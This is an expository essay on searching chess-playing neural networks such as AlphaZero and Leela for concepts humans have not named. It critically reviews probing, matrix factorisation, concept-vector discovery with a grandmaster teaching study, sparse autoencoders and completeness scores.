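Resolving captures before computing the labels, or letting the labels interact, might shrink a surrogate model's residual. But every label would still come from a list written in advance. If AlphaZero or Leela relies on a concept that chess players have never named, a regression on that list can't identify it. The regression can only leave a larger residual, in which the unnamed concept is mixed with tactics, missing interactions and the network's mistakes. Several groups have therefore looked for concepts in the network's activations and left the naming until later.

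### What a list of labels leaves out

McGrath and colleagues started with familiar concepts because they thought that if AlphaZero's activations didn't represent even these, deeper study was unlikely to be fruitful. This was a sensible first step, but their probes could only find concepts already on their list, which consisted of Stockfish's terms and 116 rules of their own.

Suppose a network's value is the sum of three independent quantities with equal variance, and players have names for two of them. Probes for the two named quantities could both reach an R² of 1 without revealing that a third exists. A surrogate that predicts the value from those two would have an R² of 0.67, which would reveal that something was missing but not identify it.

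Individual probe scores are inconclusive, since a network may judge a concept by a different formula, and a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues still found signs that their list of concepts was incomplete. The probes usually reconstructed the concepts only partially, and their scores mostly levelled off halfway through the network, perhaps because the later layers compute things outside the list.

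Lomasov and colleagues called a chess transformer's later layers "alien" based on a much shorter list of concepts. The six concepts concern open lines, knight outposts, the centre or pawn advances. The study left out endgame patterns and concepts that overlapped with others, and had no label for passed pawns, king safety or mating threats. The later layers could represent many of these familiar ideas and still produce the same scores.

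### Splitting activations into parts

McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels, non-negative matrix factorisation. It takes a table Z of activations, with a row for each example and a column for each activation, and looks for two smaller tables W and F that minimise

‖Z − WF‖², with no negative entries in W or F

Each row of F is a factor, a pattern of activations that tend to occur together, and W records how much of each factor an example contains. Suppose one example has the activations (2, 0, 4) and another has (1, 3, 2). With the factors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0), the first example is twice the first factor, and the second is the sum of the two factors. Since W and F have no negative entries, one factor can't cancel another, which tends to make factors easier to interpret as parts. The method suits AlphaZero because its blocks set negative activations to zero.

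The preprint by McGrath and colleagues reports factors that relate to the choice of move. The journal article concludes that the method found several factors a human could interpret, and that this is further evidence that the network encodes human concepts. This is probably right, but a person still has to interpret each factor, and one that nobody can describe is easy to pass over. Finding several interpretable factors also doesn't show what fraction of them are interpretable. The factors are fitted to reproduce the activations as a whole, so a large factor can have little effect on the value.

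### Comparing human games with AlphaZero's

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), first released as a preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues search AlphaZero for concepts that humans have not named. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that a vector in the network's activations can represent. They acknowledge that this definition may miss concepts the network encodes nonlinearly.

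They first asked whether AlphaZero's own games produce activations that human games don't. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and computed the rank of the activations. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary, and it roughly indicates the number of concepts.

| Layer | Grandmaster games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
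| Last layer that both heads share | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Value head, first layer | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Value head, second layer | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Policy head | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Activations from AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than those from human games in the last shared layer, and 3% more in the policy head. The input ranks are almost equal, so Schut and colleagues rule out more varied positions in AlphaZero's games as the explanation.

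Even when the input ranks are equal, new combinations of familiar facts can add directions. Suppose an activation is 1 only when Black has a pawn on h6 and White has given up the queen for two minor pieces. Human games contain each fact, but perhaps never both together in the sample. The activation would then always be 0 on the human games but vary on AlphaZero's. This would add one to the activation rank, even though both facts have names and the input rank is unchanged.

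The two value-head rows are the most relevant to the value estimate, and they show almost no difference between the two kinds of game. In the first row, both kinds reach the maximum of 64 directions, so no difference could appear. In the second, the counts are 88 and 86. This is weak evidence that the extra directions matter little to the value, because rank counts directions without measuring how much each one affects the output. Schut and colleagues went on to look for new concepts in the last shared layer and the policy head.

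### From search lines to concept vectors

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero learned late by selecting positions from its games where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. At that gap, the stronger version scores about 61% of the points against the weaker one.

They then ran AlphaZero's search on such a position and compared the line it chose with lines it rejected. They skipped pairs that the search rated about equally, because the choice between those may be arbitrary. With z⁺ for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one, they looked for the vector v that minimises

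|v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

They also included rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line a few moves later. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The inequalities need a margin, such as a difference of at least 1, because otherwise v = 0 would satisfy them all. Suppose a layer has two activations, (0.8, 0.3) on the chosen line and (0.2, 0.5) on the rejected one. The smallest vector with a margin of 1, measured by the sum of absolute values, is (1.67, 0), which uses only the first activation.

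Finding such a vector proves very little. With 16,384 activations and far fewer inequalities, some vector will nearly always satisfy the inequalities, even if the differences between the lines are random. A vector that tracked how good the player's position is would also satisfy most of them, since the search tends to choose lines that lead to positions it rates highly. Schut and colleagues therefore relied on two filters.

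The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable. For each candidate vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions whose search lines satisfy the same inequalities. They chose as the student the latest training checkpoint that agreed with AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions, and this step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. After 50 passes through a small training set, the student did as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training.

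As a control, the same student was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. But the student trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so part of its advantage may be that prototypes are better training material for chess in general.

The second filter tests for novelty. It reconstructs the concept vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, and then from those for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the first reconstruction error minus the second, so errors of 0.30 and 0.25 would give a score of 0.05. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

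The novelty filter is rather lenient, because any positive margin is enough and the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which should make AlphaZero's directions fit them better. Passing it shows that a concept is somewhat more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, but not that no human knows the concept.

### Testing four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players. According to the Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, they were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's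 move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on 8, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The changes are whole numbers of puzzles that add up to 11, so with 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses the standard error is at least about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that minimum, but the split between gains and losses is less convincing. If teaching had no effect, a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 2 would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

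The study had no control group of players. All four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's solutions for the concepts they were later tested on, so the results don't show whether they learned the concepts or got used to this kind of puzzle. After a dozen solutions in which the natural move is wrong, a strong player may start looking for unnatural ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that top players search for such moves anyway. They also mention differences in puzzle difficulty, and describe the result as a proof of concept. A control like the student network's would teach some players with AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

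The grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one found a plan useful but "not natural". They also found the positions very complicated, even after seeing the solutions. These comments are good evidence that the moves surprised experts, but a surprising move can still rest on familiar concepts.

### New concepts or better use of old ones

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreats it to e3. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king enough for White to be better after this trade, but White would be losing if the pawn were on h7.

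Players already have names for each element of this plan: provoking a weakness, exposed kings, and giving up a queen for two smaller pieces. The Lichess blogger therefore doubts how much the grandmasters learned about concepts. He thinks humans often know the idea and see it in the position, but miss a critical move in the variations or struggle to weigh one idea against another. The line from the bishop move to the end of the queen sacrifice is eleven half-moves long, so a failure of calculation is quite plausible.

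Schut and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a new concept may be closely related to general ones such as material sacrifice, and that any verbal description will resemble existing ideas because words express ideas people already have. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from humans in which concepts it treats as relevant in a given position. The graph they fitted of relationships between the concept vectors links the concept behind the bishop move to Stockfish's space term for White. The blogger points out a link in the same graph to a human-labelled concept for recaptures.

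The teaching experiment with the student network is some evidence that calculation alone does not explain these concepts. The student chose its moves in a single pass, without search, and still learned to find AlphaZero's moves in new prototypes, so something about these positions is recognisable as a pattern. But Leela's network seems to look several moves ahead within a single pass, which means that a pattern for a network may involve calculation that a human would have to do move by move.

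Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Schut and colleagues use "superhuman knowledge" both for knowledge that humans don't have and for new ways of reasoning with knowledge they do have. Grouping the two is reasonable if the goal is to teach grandmasters, since either would help them, but the difference matters more for explaining the value estimate. If AlphaZero combines familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way, a surrogate that lets the existing labels interact could capture the effect. If it calculates better, labels computed at the end of a search could capture that. Only a concept that isn't a function of the named ones would remain in the residual after both changes.

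### Sparse dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders look for many concepts at once. They approximate the activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where each d is a fixed direction, or feature, and each f says how strongly that feature is present. The training makes most of the f's zero for any given input. Unlike the search for concept vectors, this yields a whole dictionary of features, and the dictionary can have more features than there are activations.

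Researchers first had to use known labels again to check that the features correspond to anything real. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained autoencoders on activations from after the sixth layer of a chess model and an Othello model. Linear probes could already read many properties of the board from these activations, and the autoencoders recovered properties such as piece locations. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applied a variant to Leela. The variant extends Schut and colleagues' idea of comparing good and bad lines, and is designed to bring out the features that differ between them.

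The most thorough attempt so far is *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which replaces the two main components of every layer in the Leela network BT4 with sparse imitations. Each imitation has 16,384 features, about 30 of which are active on a square at any time. The paper then proposes rules for some features and measures how well they match. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its rule, and recall is the share of cases the rule covers in which the feature is active.

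| Rule for the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The square holds one of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| A pawn can capture the opponent's piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The queens can be exchanged | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A check will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| The network's value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| The network's value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

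The feature for losing a rook or queen to a check is active in only about one in nine of the cases its rule covers. The study suggests that the network splits such tactics into finer kinds than the rules describe. If so, these kinds are good candidates for unnamed concepts, since nobody has described them yet, although they would be subdivisions of a named tactic.

The study gives rules for an incomplete selection of 21 features, out of about 490,000 in the dictionaries (2 × 15 × 16,384), so the table can't show what fraction of them have a human name. In a separate test, three chess players scored how consistent features were on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the two kinds of dictionary averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's individual neurons averaged 2.05. A feature must be consistent to have a clear meaning, but a player can see that a feature is consistent without having a word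 for it.

Some features remained uninterpretable. The study lists several possible reasons, including errors in the sparse imitations and people's limited understanding of whole-board patterns. The imitations reproduce at least 60% of the variance in each component's output, so they can miss up to 40%, and the dictionary would also miss any concept in that part.

One of the study's examples shows that a dependence chess players have no name for can be a mistake. White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture at 35.8%. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects an own pawn on g2 raises it to 90.6%. The study traces the error to a chain of features that overrates defensive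 needs.

*Tracing the Thought* argues that dictionaries can identify features outside any predefined list of human concepts. That seems true of the method, but most of the paper's examples are recognisable. In one, the network prefers a checkmating move partly because it also stops the opponent's mating threat. In another, it finds a sacrifice for reasons the paper compares to a grandmaster's. The features for high and low values show that the last layer contains the network's evaluation of the position, but they don't show which concepts contributed to it.

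### How much of the value the unnamed concepts carry

None of these studies measures how much of the value estimate is explained by concepts without human labels. Non-negative factorisation describes activations, Schut and colleagues measure agreement on moves, and *Tracing the Thought* follows the effects of features on move probabilities. A concept found in the policy head can't affect the value, because that head only produces move probabilities.

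A new concept could also account for very little variance because it is rare. A concept that applies in 1% of positions and raises the value by 0.3 there contributes a variance of about 0.0009, which is 0.4% of the total if the values have a variance of 0.25. Fifty independent concepts of this kind would account for about 18%. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagree, so theirs may well be rare.

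Completeness scores offer a more direct way to measure what a list of concepts misses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, developed them for networks that classify images and text. They cut the network at one layer and represent each concept as a direction in that layer's activations. For each input they compute how strongly each concept is present, and set weak scores to zero. They then train a small network g to rebuild the layer's activations from these scores alone, and feed the result through the rest of the original network. If A is the accuracy this achieves, the completeness score is

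(A − accuracy of random guessing) / (accuracy of the full network − accuracy of random guessing)

If the full network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the concepts give the right answer 80% of the time, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75. For a chess network's value estimate, one could use R² instead, with the original value as the target and the value computed from the rebuilt activations as the prediction.

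Unlike a surrogate model, this method keeps the last part of the network in place, so the concepts don't have to imitate the value head and only have to supply the information it needs. The concept scores also come from the network's activations, so the list would contain the network's own version of king safety, as far as a probe can find it, instead of Stockfish's formula.

Rebuilding the activations requires training g, which can take a long time, as the later paper *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out. The paper shows that for a single yes/no concept and a yes/no prediction, the accuracy of predicting the network's output from the concept can be calculated from simple averages. Suppose the concept "White is ahead in material" holds in half of all positions, and the network favours White in 80% of those and in 30% of the others. The best guess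 from the concept alone is then right in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 70% = 75% of positions.

A low completeness score can be misleading when concepts work only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of independent yes/no concepts are true. If a list leaves out just one of them, predictions based on it are no better than guessing, and its completeness score is 0. This makes the missing concept seem to explain the whole output, although the listed ones are just as necessary.

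A high score can also be misleading. AlphaZero's value head begins by reducing the last shared layer to 64 weighted sums, so a list of the 64 corresponding directions would be complete for the value even if no chess player could say what any of them meant. Yeh and colleagues say that a high score for concepts that make no sense to people may show that the network relies on concepts that are hard to explain. The score is useful only if people already understand the concepts on the list.

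No published study seems to have computed a completeness score for a chess network. This is a little surprising, because Been Kim, who helped propose the score, co-wrote both the probing study of AlphaZero and the study with the four grandmasters.
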